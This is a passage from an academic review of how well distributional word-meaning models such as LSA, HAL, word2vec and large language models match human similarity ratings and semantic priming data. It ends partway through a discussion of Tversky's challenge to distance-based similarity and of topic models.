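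Researchers can also ask a large language model for ratings directly instead of computing them from vectors. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) did this with 659 pairs that people had rated for both similarity and relatedness. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings correlated at .85 with the human ratings on each scale. Averaging the ratings of three models, including DeepSeek-V4, raised the correlations to .89 for similarity and .88 for relatedness. Because a language model can be prompted separately for similarity and relatedness, it can rank the pairs differently on each, whereas a single list of cosines gives only one ranking. These figures are not directly comparable with the scores above, because they come from different pairs and use ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation.

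### When raters disagree

Researchers often treat agreement between raters as the highest score a model could meaningfully reach. A model had already exceeded that limit on WordSim-353 in 2012, scoring .71 when the average agreement between two raters was .61. Hill and colleagues cite this as a reason to build a harder benchmark, but they also mention a fairer comparison. Since a model's score measures its agreement with the average of all the raters, it should be compared with how well a single rater agrees with the average of the others. For WordSim-353, that agreement is .76, above the model's .71.

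The second figure is higher because averaging cancels out much of the raters' individual error. If each rating is a shared opinion plus random error, and raters' errors are independent, the correlation between one rater and the average of a very large group is the square root of the correlation between two raters. For SimLex-999 this gives √.67, or about .82. Cohere's model scores .69, which is higher than the .67 agreement between two raters but well below the .82 expected between a typical rater and the average.

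The .82 is also not an upper limit for a model. On the same assumption, the average of 50 raters contains so little error that a model of the shared opinion could score above .99. OpenAI's .81 on WordSim-353 means that its ranking is closer to the group's average than a typical rater's is, but it may still leave room for improvement.

But some disagreements are systematic. Two raters may have different ideas of what counts as similar, in which case their average rating represents neither view. *Just Rank* (2022) lists the vague definition of similarity first among its objections to these benchmarks. Even specialists disagree about particular cases. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance* (Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo, 2016) gives *film* and *cinema* as an example of related but dissimilar words, although in British English *cinema* can also mean the art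 of film.

### Ambiguous words and common words

*Bank* and *money* score 8.5 in WordSim-353. The raters saw the words without a sentence, but they must have been thinking of a financial institution. Faruqui and colleagues note that a model scores lower if its vector for *bank* also reflects the riverside sense, even though that sense is correct. Hill and colleagues argue that the second word normally makes clear which sense of the first is relevant. Human raters probably do use the second word this way, but a model with one fixed vector for *bank* cannot adjust it to suit *money*.

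For models with several vectors per word, researchers must also choose which vectors to compare, and the score partly reflects that choice. *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021) tried three methods, including comparing the two closest vectors and comparing averages.

Some researchers have instead collected ratings for words in sentences, where *bank* should get a low rating with *money* if the sentence is about a river. Contextual models can also use the surrounding sentence. Lake and Murphy took BERT's vector for *bank* from "She swims toward the bank" and found a cosine of .74 with *shore* and .51 with *ATM*. For "She deposits it at the bank", the cosines were .51 with *shore* and .66 with *ATM*.

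Word frequency can distort the cosines too. Faruqui and colleagues cite a finding that the 1,000 nearest neighbours of the r-th most common word in a corpus have an average frequency rank of about 1,000 × r^0.17. This gives about 2,200 for the 100th most common word and about 4,800 for the 10,000th. Common words therefore tend to have common neighbours, and two words with similar frequencies can get a higher cosine than their meanings justify.

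### Tuning on the test, and seeing the answers

Machine-learning researchers normally choose a model's settings on one set of examples and test it on another. Faruqui and colleagues point out that word-pair benchmarks are not split this way, so researchers often choose settings by looking at the same scores they report. Landauer and Dumais likewise chose the number of dimensions for LSA using the synonym test on which they reported its score.

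In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Cohere's model scored .69 on SimLex-999 with the prompt "Represent the semantic concept:". The same prompt lowered its WordSim-353 score from .72 to .65, so the paper reports the result of a different prompt for WordSim-353. Someone who had to choose one prompt in advance could not have got both reported scores.

A simple remedy is to choose the settings on one benchmark and report scores on others. When Baroni and colleagues used the best settings for Rubenstein and Goodenough's 65 pairs, the predictive model's score fell only from .75 to .71 on WordSim-353 and from .80 to .79 on MEN. Its lead over count-based models was therefore not due to tuning on those tests.

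Many reported differences between models may also be due to chance. By a standard approximation, a correlation of .75 has a 95% confidence interval of about .62 to .84 with 65 pairs, .70 to .79 with 353 and .73 to .77 with 3,000. Two models tested on the same pairs can differ reliably by less than these ranges suggest, because their errors tend to fall on the same pairs. Faruqui and colleagues recommend a significance test that accounts for this, and say that researchers had consistently omitted such tests. They cite an analysis which found that improvements reported on the small benchmarks were not statistically significant.

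A further problem with large language models is that they may have been trained on the ratings themselves. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) links to a public website that hosts the SimLex-999 ratings. A model that had memorised them could reproduce the human ranking without working out how similar any two words are. It is hard to know how often this happens, because companies such as OpenAI and Cohere do not disclose how they trained their models. Researchers could check by collecting ratings for new pairs and testing models trained before those ratings were published. The original LSA was trained on a children's encyclopaedia, which doesn't contain word-pair ratings, so its scores, though lower, are in this respect cleaner evidence of what a model can learn about word meaning from text.

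### Do the ratings predict anything else?

Many engineers care about word-pair scores only as a quick way to find vectors that will be useful for other tasks. Chiu and colleagues tested whether they serve this purpose. They trained word2vec on 3.8 billion words with nine window sizes, from 1 word to 30, and scored each version on eight benchmarks. They then used the vectors in programs that label parts of speech, divide sentences into phrases and find names. Here are some of the results for the smallest and largest windows:

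| Test | Window of 1 | Window of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | .62 | .70 |
| MEN | .67 | .72 |
| SimLex-999 | .34 | .27 |
| labelling parts of speech | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| finding phrases | 91.4 | 86.0 |
| finding names | 85.2 | 83.7 |

Wider windows improved the scores on WordSim-353 and MEN but made the vectors worse for all three practical tasks. When Chiu and colleagues ranked the nine versions of the vectors, the MEN ranking correlated with the practical-task rankings at −.83 to −.98. Six of the eight benchmarks gave negative correlations on every task, so choosing a version at random would have been better than relying on any of those six. SimLex-999, by contrast, gave correlations of .85 to 1.00.

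The likely reason is that a narrow window mostly captures a word's grammatical role, while a wide one also picks up words on the same topic. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of one word around *discovers* includes *scientist* and *star*, and a wider one adds *telescope*. Topical neighbours raise the cosines of related words, which helps with MEN, but labelling parts of speech depends on which words play similar roles in a sentence.

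These results concern one model, one setting and three rather similar tasks. The vectors that do best on MEN might well work best for sorting documents by topic, and Hill and colleagues expect relatedness to be more useful for such work. But Faruqui and colleagues cite two other studies that found no strong correlation between word-pair scores and performance on tasks such as text classification and sentiment analysis. They recommend testing vectors directly on the intended task.

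### The case for keeping the benchmarks

Even Faruqui and colleagues acknowledge that word-pair tests are fast and take little computation. A researcher can compute the cosines for 999 pairs almost instantly, whereas testing vectors in a practical system requires building and training the system first. Some word-pair tests may also be better than others. Chiu and colleagues' results count strongly against using MEN to choose vectors for labelling parts of speech, but they support using SimLex-999.

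Failure to predict other tasks also matters less for LSA and HAL as psychological theories. Psychologists want to explain how people judge word meanings, and the ratings record those judgements. A theory of semantic memory should explain why people find *cup* more similar to *mug* than to *coffee*, even if the explanation doesn't help a computer find names in a newspaper. For this purpose, it matters most that the raters understood the instructions and answered consistently, and SimLex-999 does fairly well on both.

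Benchmarks are often most informative when a model does badly, since a low score on well-designed pairs can reveal a specific fault. SimLex-999 showed that LSA tended to confuse similarity with relatedness, a fault that its good result on the synonym test had not revealed.

Hill and colleagues found that word2vec did better than LSA on nouns, verbs and adjectives alike in SimLex-999. But on the quarter of the pairs with the most concrete words, a version of LSA with a ten-word window beat word2vec. They suggest that counting co-occurrences may capture the meanings of concrete words better, and that prediction may suit abstract words better.

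## What LSA and HAL predict about semantic priming

People who rate word pairs have time to think, and their ratings depend on how they understand the instructions. Priming experiments try to avoid these problems by measuring how fast people respond to a word, without asking them what it means. Semantic priming is the tendency to respond faster to a word after a related word than after an unrelated one. Lund and Burgess relied heavily on priming to show that HAL's distances matter psychologically, and later researchers tested LSA in the same way.

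### Deciding whether *butter* is a word

In the lexical decision task, a participant sees a string of letters, called the target, such as *butter* or *kivied*, and presses one key if it is a word and another if it isn't. Another word, the prime, appears just before the target. In 1971 David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt gave an early demonstration that people recognise *butter* faster after *bread* than after *floor*. The difference between the two reaction times is the priming effect. In one condition of a large experiment reported in *Predicting semantic priming at the item level* (Hutchison, Balota and colleagues, 2007), young adults took 591 milliseconds on average after a related prime and 651 after an unrelated one, an effect of 60 milliseconds. Some experiments use a naming task instead, in which the participant reads the target aloud.

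The usual explanation at the time came from a model of memory that Allan Collins and Ross Quillian had proposed in 1969. Each concept is a node in a network, with links to related concepts. Reading *bread* activates its node, and the activation spreads along the links to *butter*, so the reader then needs less evidence to recognise *butter*. If this is right, the size of the priming effect measures how close two concepts are in memory. Priming therefore seemed an ideal test for a model that represents meanings as points in a space. Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert (2017), in *Explaining human performance in psycholinguistic tasks with models of semantic similarity*, prefer it to the synonym test that made LSA well known. They see no reason to expect the model that scores highest on that test to be the most humanlike, unless the aim is to model academic over-achievers.

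Priming reflects participants' strategies as well as their memory. The use of strategies depends heavily on the interval between the start of the prime and the start of the target. With an interval of about a quarter of a second or less, people have little time to do anything deliberate, but with a second or more they can use the prime to guess the target. In lexical decision they can also check whether the target goes with the prime, since a string that does must be a word. Hutchison and colleagues found an average priming effect of 30 milliseconds with an interval of 250 milliseconds, and 52 milliseconds with an interval of 1,250. People also show more priming when a larger share of the pairs in the experiment are related.

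### HAL's distances and reaction times

Lund and Burgess compared HAL's distances with people's reaction times to word pairs from an earlier study by Christine Chiarello and colleagues, along with unrelated pairs as controls. The target appeared 250 milliseconds after the start of the prime. Lund and Burgess built six versions of HAL's table, with windows of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 words, and measured distances in each using the Minkowski formula with r set to 1, 1.5 and 2. This gave 18 correlations between the distance separating two words and the time people took to recognise the second.

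All 18 correlations were statistically significant, ranging from .22 to .36. The highest came from a window of eight words and r = 1 (city-block distance). The psychologist Roger Shepard had suggested in 1980 that values of r near 1 might suit meanings best. Lund and Burgess also point out that in a 1977 experiment by Ira Fischler, people's similarity ratings had a correlation of only .31 with priming. HAL predicted priming about as well without using human ratings.

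A correlation of .36 means that distance accounts for about 13% of the variation in reaction times, and one of .22 for about 5%. Even this may overstate how finely HAL measures relatedness, because the pairs included unrelated controls, which on average are farther apart in HAL and take people longer to respond to. That difference alone could produce a correlation, even if HAL distances did not predict which of two related pairs would show more priming. Fischler's figure concerns the size of the priming effect, so the two correlations don't measure quite the same thing.

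### *Table* and *bed*, *coffee* and *cup*

By the 1990s psychologists were arguing about whether priming depends on similarity or association between words. *Table* and *bed* are similar, since both are furniture, but people don't often respond to *table* with *bed* in association tests. *Mold* and *bread* are associated but not similar. In a study reported in 1992, Jennifer Shelton and Randi Martin discouraged strategies by having people respond to every word in a continuous sequence, so that nobody could tell which words formed a pair. Only associated pairs showed priming. On their account, fast automatic priming depends on association, and similarity helps only when people can use it deliberately.

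Lund, Burgess and Atchley (1995), in *Semantic and Associative Priming in High-Dimensional Semantic Space*, used HAL to measure the distances between the words in Shelton and Martin's pairs. The scale is arbitrary, but unrelated pairs averaged a little over 400 units. Several of the similar pairs were far apart, including *maid* and *wife* at 580 and *peas* and *grapes* at 541. Some of the associated pairs were very close, such as *road* and *street* at 170 and *girl* and *boy* at 215. Lund and colleagues suggested that the similar pairs had failed to show priming because they weren't similar enough, and that the associated pairs had shown it because many of them were also similar.

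This led to a prediction that later experiments supported. Burgess reports that Ken McRae and Stephen Boisvert repeated Shelton and Martin's procedure with unassociated pairs that people rated as more similar. These pairs showed robust priming, while the original ones again showed none. Burgess also cites a study of patients with visual neglect, a condition in which brain damage leaves people unaware of things on one side. Similar but unassociated primes sped up the patients' responses even when they appeared on the neglected side. The patients didn't know that these primes had appeared, so a deliberate strategy can hardly explain the effect.

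*Coffee* and *cup*, one of Shelton and Martin's associated pairs, are 575 units apart in HAL, farther than the average unrelated pair. This fits what HAL's vectors represent, since *coffee* and *cup* rarely fill the same place in a sentence.

To separate the two relations properly, Lund and colleagues took Chiarello's pairs, which come in three kinds: similar only, associated only, and both. They computed a priming effect for HAL by subtracting the distance of each related pair from that of an unrelated pair with the same target. They also ran the experiment with 64 students. Lund, Burgess and Audet (1996), in *Dissociating Semantic and Associative Word Relationships Using High-Dimensional Semantic Space*, then repeated it with new unrelated pairs and 22 students. Here are the priming effects from both studies, in HAL's units and in milliseconds:

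| Kind of pair | Example | HAL, 1995 | People, 1995 | HAL, 1996 | People, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| similar only | *table*–*bed* | 66 | 30 ms | 37 | 37 ms |
| associated only | *mold*–*bread* | 17 | 11 ms | 18 | 43 ms |
| both | *uncle*–*aunt* | 60 | 28 ms | 78 | 38 ms |

In 1995, Lund and colleagues found reliable priming in both HAL and the students for the two kinds of similar pair, but not for pairs that were only associated. They called the two sets of results "virtually identical" and concluded that similarity drives priming.

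In the 1996 study, the results for people and HAL no longer matched. Earlier researchers had found priming from association alone, so the team suspected that the unrelated pairs used in 1995 were a poor baseline. With new unrelated pairs, the students showed 43 milliseconds of priming for the associated pairs, the largest of the three effects. HAL still showed no reliable effect. (Burgess mistakenly wrote in a 1998 review that the 1995 experiment found priming for all three kinds of pair in people. Only the 1996 experiment did.) Lund and colleagues took the new result as further evidence that HAL represents similarity and not association, which is a reasonable description of HAL. But the 1995 paper had cited HAL's match with people as evidence that its vectors are psychologically realistic. By the same standard, the 1996 mismatch is evidence against them, at least as a complete account of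 priming.

The dissociation within HAL is also less clear than it appears in the table. HAL's priming effect was reliable for similar pairs and not for associated ones, but a direct test of whether the two effects differed found no reliable difference in either year (p = .28 both times). In 1995, the associated pairs were slightly closer together in HAL than the similar pairs, at 322 units against 347. Their priming effect was small because the unrelated pairs used for comparison happened to be close too, at 339. The 1996 paper concedes that "a blanket declaration of lack of associativity" in HAL would be premature.

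### Does association prime on its own?

Other researchers' experiments don't settle whether HAL's emphasis on similarity is correct. *Is semantic priming due to association strength or feature overlap?*, by Hutchison, summarises Margery Lucas's 2000 meta-analysis of many priming studies as finding strong evidence for priming from meaning alone, and none for priming from association alone. HAL shows the same pattern, which would make the students' 43-millisecond result from 1996 look like an exception.

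Hutchison reviewed the same literature study by study and came to a different view. Many of the pairs that researchers had described as purely semantic were moderately or strongly associated, so a meta-analysis that relies on those labels will attribute some of the priming caused by association to similarity. He found no good evidence of automatic priming for unassociated members of the same category, such as *horse* and *deer*, though he allowed that some other shared features, especially a shared function, may produce it. He thought the evidence for priming from association alone was strong. Overall, he concluded that both association and similarity contribute.

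The two sides disagree partly because association and relatedness in meaning are hard to separate. Most strong associates are also related in meaning, and a pair that no one produces in an association test may still be weakly associated. If Hutchison is right, HAL models one of at least two sources of priming. LSA, which gives high cosines to words from the same topic, might do better with the other.

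### Two kinds of mole

Landauer and Dumais tested LSA on priming where the prime is the end of a short passage. In an experiment by Robert Till, Ernest Mross and Walter Kintsch (1988), people read passages that ended in an ambiguous word and then made a lexical decision. In one passage, a gardener runs a hose to the holes in his yard and hopes the water will solve his problem with the mole. In another, a doctor hints at a serious reason to remove a patient's mole.

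Immediately after *mole*, people responded faster to both *ground* and *face*, whichever passage they had read. A few tenths of a second later, they still responded faster only to the word that suited the passage. Responses to words for something the reader could infer, such as *drown* for the first passage and *cancer* for the second, sped up later still. Readers seem to briefly consider both senses of an ambiguous word, then settle on one before working out what the passage implies.

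LSA's single vector for *mole* covers both senses. Landauer and Dumais found that the ambiguous words had average cosines of .20 and .21 with words related to their two senses, compared with .07 for unrelated control words. This resembles the first stage, in which both senses are active. They then represented each passage by the average of its words' vectors. In 37 of the 56 passages, this average was closer to the word for the right sense than to the one for the wrong sense. Guessing would get about 28 right on average and reach 37 only about 1% of the time.

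The result shows that averaging vectors can partly resolve an ambiguity without grammar or a list of senses. But the model produced the wrong sense in 19 passages, and readers would seldom make such errors as taking the gardener's mole for a blemish.

The larger gap is that LSA doesn't explain the time course of priming, which was the main finding of the original experiment. LSA provides two measurements, one for the word and one for the passage. To match the human data, we have to assume that the word's own vector acts first and that the passage takes over about 300 milliseconds later. That is plausible, and Kintsch's theory of comprehension works in much this way, but the vectors don't imply it. They also don't explain why inferences take longer than choosing a sense. HAL has the same problem, because its distances are fixed and can't explain why priming changes with the interval between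 prime and target without an added process that uses them.

### From *lion* to *stripes*

People respond slightly faster to *stripes* after *lion*, although lions don't have stripes. The usual explanation for this effect, called mediated priming, is that *lion* activates *tiger*, which activates *stripes*. Collins and Quillian's network predicts mediated priming directly, and Hutchison considers it the strongest evidence that activation spreads automatically between associates.

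Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1992 that mediated priming doesn't require spreading activation. They suggested that *lion* and *stripes* have a weak but direct relation, and that people respond faster to any pair that is somewhat familiar as a combination. A vector model seems well suited to testing the two accounts against each other, since it gives a direct distance between *lion* and *stripes*. If McKoon and Ratcliff were right, mediated pairs should lie closer together than unrelated ones.

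Livesay and Burgess (1997), in *Mediated Priming in High-dimensional Meaning Space*, first repeated the effect with 31 students and 48 mediated pairs. The students responded in 538 milliseconds after a mediated prime and 560 after an unrelated one. The effect was reliable across students but not across word pairs, so Livesay and Burgess looked for differences among the pairs. They judged that the words in 25 pairs share a context, as *lion* and *stripes* do in talk about tigers. The words in the other 23, such as *summer* and *snow*, seemed not to. The first group showed 54 milliseconds of priming and the second none. They drew this distinction by intuition after seeing the weak result, so it needs confirmation on new pairs.

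In HAL, the mediated pairs were slightly farther apart than the unrelated pairs, even in the group that showed priming. Livesay and Burgess also counted how often each pair occurred together within ten words in a corpus of 300 million words. The correlation between these counts and priming was .013. They concluded that neither a weak relation in meaning nor direct co-occurrence explains the effect, and they titled their 1998 follow-up *Mediated Priming does not Rely on Weak Semantic Relatedness or Local Co-occurrence*. In their view, *lion* primes *stripes* because each shares contexts with *tiger*.

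This uses an awkward result for HAL as an argument against a rival theory, which works only if HAL detects every direct relation that matters. Lund and colleagues had already found that it misses some relations people respond to, such as the one between *mold* and *bread*. *Lion* and *stripes* are likewise connected by topic and can't replace each other in a sentence. The count of co-occurrences is a better check, but it wasn't corrected for how common the words are. HAL also lacks any mechanism for moving from *lion* to *tiger* to *stripes*. Explaining the effect this way would require adding one, and it would look much like spreading activation.

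In *The Direct Route*, Lowe and McDonald (2000) got the opposite result with a different vector model. It reproduced the graded priming effects that McKoon and Ratcliff had found, using the same word pairs, and the mediated priming in Livesay and Burgess's human data. The mediated pairs therefore do have a weak direct relation in this model's space. LSA results partly agree. Hutchison and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which Dorothee Chwilla and Herman Kolk found that pairs from mediated priming experiments tend to have weak to moderate cosines in LSA. Words such as *lion* and *stripes* can easily occur in the same article.

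Michael Jones, Walter Kintsch and Douglas Mewhort made the most systematic comparison in 2006, using data from many published experiments with semantic, associative and mediated pairs. As Günther, Dudschig and Kaup (2016) summarise it in *Predicting Lexical Priming Effects from Distributional Semantic Similarities*, LSA was better at predicting priming between associates, such as *tiger* and *cage*, and HAL was better for similar words, such as *tiger* and *lion*. Jones and Mewhort's own model, BEAGLE, combines information about which words share a context with information about word order. It starts with a random vector for each word and updates it as it processes text. The comparison supports the idea that people are sensitive to both association and similarity. Whether LSA or HAL fits better depends on the experiment, so neither model's distances can represent how memory is organised in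 general.

### From averages to single pairs

All the successes so far concern groups of word pairs. The words in related pairs are closer together in the model than those in unrelated pairs, and people respond to related pairs faster. But a network in which every pair is either linked or unlinked would also predict faster responses to related pairs. A model that gives *bread* and *butter* an exact distance should also predict which related pairs show more priming than others.

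Hutchison and colleagues tested this with 300 word pairs, 108 younger adults and 95 older ones. In each pair, the target was the most common response to the prime in an association test. Some participants did lexical decision and others did naming, with a short or a long interval between prime and target. The researchers used multiple regression to estimate how much each of fifteen measures contributed to predicting priming when the others stayed the same. The measures included the length and frequency of both words, how fast people normally recognise them, the strength of the association in each direction, and the LSA cosine. Here are the standardised coefficients for five of them, averaged over both intervals. A coefficient of .35 means that priming rises by .35 standard deviations when the measure rises by one standard deviation.

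| Measure | Lexical decision | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| time people normally take to recognise the target | .35 | .14 |
| length of the related prime | −.24 | −.18 |
| association from prime to target | .13 | .17 |
| association from target to prime | .14 | .05 |
| LSA cosine | .02 | .03 |

The best predictor of priming in lexical decision was how slowly people recognise the target word, not how it is related to the prime. Slowly recognised words gain more from a related prime, perhaps because the prime has more time to help. Association contributed a little. LSA similarity contributed almost nothing, and its effect was not significant in either task at either interval. Hutchison and colleagues conclude that their results support theories based on spreading activation or shared features, but not theories that attribute priming to the kind of contextual similarity LSA measures.

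LSA's cosines for these pairs ranged from .05 to .96, so a lack of variation does not explain its failure. Some of the cosines were odd, though. *Dagger* and *knife* had a cosine of .27, while *flesh* and *knife*, a supposedly unrelated pair, had one of .49. The researchers dropped eight targets for which the unrelated prime had a higher cosine than the related one. The test was also hard for LSA. Every related pair was strongly associated, so the test covered only the top end of the range, and LSA had to add to what association already predicted. LSA's cosines correlated .29 with association from target to prime, so the association measure may have accounted for some of what LSA could otherwise have predicted.

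### How much is there to predict?

Priming effects for single pairs are very noisy. With young adults and the short interval, the average effect in lexical decision was 42 milliseconds, but the effects for individual pairs ranged from −297 (slower after the related prime) to 359. Few psychologists would believe that a strong associate really slows people down by about 300 milliseconds. Each pair's effect is the difference between two averages of only a handful of responses, so it contains the errors in both.

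To measure the noise, Hutchison and colleagues divided the participants into two halves and compared the priming effects of the same pairs in each. With ordinary reaction times, the correlation between the halves was .08, which would leave almost nothing to predict. They then expressed each reaction time relative to the participant's own average and spread, so that slow and erratic responders no longer dominated. The correlation rose to .61 for both tasks together, with .40 for lexical decision and .51 for naming. Response times to targets after a neutral prime, the word *blank*, were more reliable, at .79.

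Effects for individual people can be even less stable. Hutchison and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Jennifer Stolz, Derek Besner and Thomas Carr that measured each person's priming on two occasions. When half of the word trials were related, the correlations between the two occasions ranged from .27 to .43. When only a quarter were related, two of the three correlations were slightly below zero. Having fewer related trials discourages strategies, so priming in that condition should reveal the most about automatic processes.

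Together, the fifteen measures explained 25% of the variance in priming for lexical decision and 10% for naming. Hutchison and colleagues call 25% impressive because, by their estimate, only 61% was explainable. The lexical decision figure of .40 would be a fairer comparison for that task and would make the result look better. But fifteen useless measures would explain about 5% of the variance across this many pairs by chance, so the result for naming is modest. Noise limits how well any model can predict priming, but it can't by itself explain LSA's failure, because association and how quickly people respond to the target did predict priming in the same data.

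### Choosing pairs by their cosines

Günther and colleagues object that nearly all these studies start with pairs known to show priming, then check whether a model places them close together. This method can reveal that a model misses some priming, but not that it gives high cosines to pairs that show no priming, because such pairs never enter the experiment. Researchers may also pick pairs they sense will show priming. Hutchison and colleagues cite evidence that experts can guess which of two words people will recognise faster, even when the words are matched for length and frequency.

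Günther and colleagues therefore used the model to choose the word pairs. They took a fixed set of German words, assigned each a range of cosines, and randomly chose a partner whose cosine with the word fell in that range, subject to limits on length and frequency. If cosines predict priming, people should respond faster as the cosine rises, whatever the words are. The team had already found this effect for LSA, but with a corpus of only about 5 million words. For the new study they used about 880 million words and built two models, one that counts words by document, like LSA, and one that counts neighbours within three words, like HAL. The models were otherwise alike. Both corrected the counts for word frequency and used SVD to reduce the vectors to 300 dimensions, so the second was much more refined than the HAL of 1996.

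In the first experiment, with 44 participants and pairs chosen by their LSA cosines, only the HAL cosines reliably predicted reaction times. In the second, with pairs chosen by their HAL cosines, both models' cosines did. The combined data favoured HAL. These results provide stronger evidence than the earlier comparisons did that closeness in a vector space is enough to produce some priming, and that priming increases with closeness. They also support Hutchison and colleagues' doubts about LSA specifically, since its cosines did not reliably predict reaction times even for pairs chosen to spread those cosines evenly.

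Mandera and colleagues used a much larger set of English data, from the Semantic Priming Project (Hutchison et al., 2013). They compared counting models like HAL with the two versions of word2vec, which are predictive models, and found that the predictive models usually fitted human data better across priming and several other tasks. Günther and colleagues report that, for priming, a counting model with the best settings did as well as the predictive models, and that a window of three words worked best. Lund and Burgess had found that a window of eight words worked best, but their vectors did not correct for common words.

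Mandera and colleagues think the predictive models have a theoretical advantage even when the scores are equal, because word2vec learns in small steps from its errors. Psychologists have long used a similar rule, the Rescorla–Wagner model, to explain how animals learn that one event signals another. Mandera and colleagues claim only that word2vec is a better starting point for a realistic model of a person. Priming data alone can't test this claim, because a counting model that produces the same distances in a different way will predict the same reaction times.

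*Study 2.1*, a chapter on semantic priming, reports that they also found similarity computed from text explained priming better than human associations did. Hutchison and colleagues found the reverse with LSA. The difference may come from the models, since LSA did worse than HAL in Günther's experiments too, or from the word pairs, since Hutchison and colleagues used only the strongest associates. Association norms are also a coarse measure for pairs that aren't strong associates. Two words score zero if nobody gives one in response to the other, whether they are *horse* and *deer* or *horse* and *carburetor*, while a vector model computes a cosine for each pair.

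## Where human similarity does not behave like distance

Priming and rating tests check whether words that are close in a model are also close for people. Distances between points also obey general rules, whatever the points stand for. If people's similarity judgements break those rules, meanings can't simply be points whose distances determine those judgements.

### The rules of distance

In mathematics, a distance has to meet three conditions. A point is at distance 0 from itself and farther than that from any other point. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, which is called symmetry. And a detour through a third point can't be shorter than the direct route, which is the triangle inequality:

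d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c)

HAL's distances meet all three conditions. LSA's cosine is not itself a distance, but the angle between two vectors is, so similar limits apply to the cosine. It is symmetric, because multiplying two lists of numbers gives the same result in either order. The triangle inequality also sets a minimum for the third cosine when two pairs of words are close:

cos(a, c) ≥ cos(a, b) × cos(b, c) − sin(a, b) × sin(b, c)

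If *a* and *b* have a cosine of .9, and so do *b* and *c*, then *a* and *c* must have a cosine of at least .62. With two cosines of .8 the minimum is .28. With two of .7 the minimum is only −.02, so very little is ruled out. The triangle inequality therefore matters only for words that are very close together, while symmetry applies to every pair.

### North Korea and China

In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) questioned whether human judgments of similarity follow the rules of distance. He noted that statements of similarity have a direction. People say that a son resembles his father, and that an ellipse is like a circle, but seldom the reverse. The more prominent item usually comes second, as the standard for the comparison.

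Tversky and Itamar Gati tested this with 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico. They asked 69 Israeli students which of two phrases they preferred for each pair. In all 21 pairs, most students put the less prominent country first. For example, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse.

People may prefer one phrase even if similarity itself is symmetric, so two further groups of 77 students rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale. For example, one group rated how similar the USSR was to Poland, and the other rated how similar Poland was to the USSR. Average ratings were reliably higher when the less prominent country came first.

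The wording may still explain some of the asymmetry. *similar and similar concepts* reports five experiments in which the same asymmetry appeared for 20 predicates that seem symmetrical, including *equal* and *identical*. Equality must hold in both directions, so people may be responding to what a speaker implies by choosing one noun as the subject.

Another of Tversky's experiments is harder to explain this way because it used no sentences. He and Yoav Cohen briefly showed 32 people two block letters, one after the other, and asked whether they were the same. One letter was a standard that people knew in advance. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. Some comparisons are therefore asymmetric even when grammar plays no part, though letters are very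 different from word meanings.

### Features instead of coordinates

Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features. Let A be the features of a, and B those of b. Their similarity is

S(a, b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A only) − β f(B only),

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise similarity, and features that belong to only one of the two lower it. Tversky assumed that people concentrate on the subject of the comparison, so α is larger than β.

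Suppose that a person knows ten equally prominent facts about China and four about North Korea, and that three of them are the same. (The numbers are invented.) With θ = 1, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the results are:

- North Korea to China: 3 − 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 7 = 2.0
- China to North Korea: 3 − 0.3 × 7 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

China's seven unshared features count for more when China is the subject. When people are asked how similar the two countries are to each other, neither is the subject, so α equals β and the asymmetry disappears. The formula also explains why similarity often looks symmetric. Tversky thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many contexts but not a universal principle.

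Tversky tested whether features predict similarity by having 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles and another 48 rate the similarity of every pair. The ratings correlated .68 with the number of shared features and −.36 with the number of unshared ones. But the theory relies on people to supply the features, and Landauer and Dumais objected that this leads to a regress. If bats and birds are similar because both have wings, the theory must still explain why a bat's wing and a bird's wing count as the same feature.

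Tversky was more cautious about the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He said such examples cast doubt on the rule without refuting it, since ratings rank pairs by similarity but don't give true distances.

### Testing LSA on word associations

Thirty years later, Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007) applied Tversky's argument to LSA in *Topics in Semantic Representation*. They trained LSA on American school texts and compared its cosines with people's responses in the Florida association norms.

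Word associations are very asymmetric. *Keg* makes people think of *beer*, but *beer* rarely makes them think of *keg*. Griffiths and his co-authors found 45,063 pairs in which at least one word brought up the other. In 86% of them, the response was at least ten times as likely in one direction as in the other. LSA gives each pair the same cosine both ways, so it can't predict this asymmetry.

Associations also seem to violate the triangle inequality. *Asteroid* suggests *belt*, and *belt* suggests *buckle*, but *asteroid* and *buckle* are almost unrelated. In LSA, *belt* has the 13th-highest cosine with *asteroid*, and *buckle* has the second-highest with *belt*. As a result, *buckle* ranks 41st for *asteroid*, ahead of *tail*, *impact* and *shower*. Such clear errors are hard to find because LSA usually places one of the associated pairs far apart.

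The third problem is how neighbours are spread among words. A few words are responses to a huge number of cues, while most are responses to only a few. If two words are linked whenever one brings up the other, the share of words with k links is roughly proportional to 1/k³, so words with twice as many links are about eight times rarer. This pattern is hard to produce with points in a space. On a line, a point can be the nearest neighbour of only two others, and on a flat surface of only five, yet *fruit* should be close to *apple*, *orange*, *banana* and many more. Using hundreds of dimensions raises the limit, but linking words with high LSA cosines still gave the wrong distribution.

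### Topics instead of points

Griffiths and colleagues proposed a topic model as an alternative. It uses statistical inference to find topics in the same table of words and passages that LSA uses, and describes each passage as a mixture of those topics. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word. *Money* and *loans* might have high probabilities in one topic, and *river* and *woods* in another, while *bank* has a fairly high probability in both.

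To predict associations, the model treats the cue as evidence about the topic, then works out how likely each other word is:

P(response | cue) = Σ P(response | topic) × P(topic | cue)

Here is an invented example with two topics that are equally common overall:

| | space topic | clothing topic |
|---|---|---|
| *asteroid* | .02 | 0 |
| *belt* | .02 | .02 |
| *buckle* | 0 | .01 |

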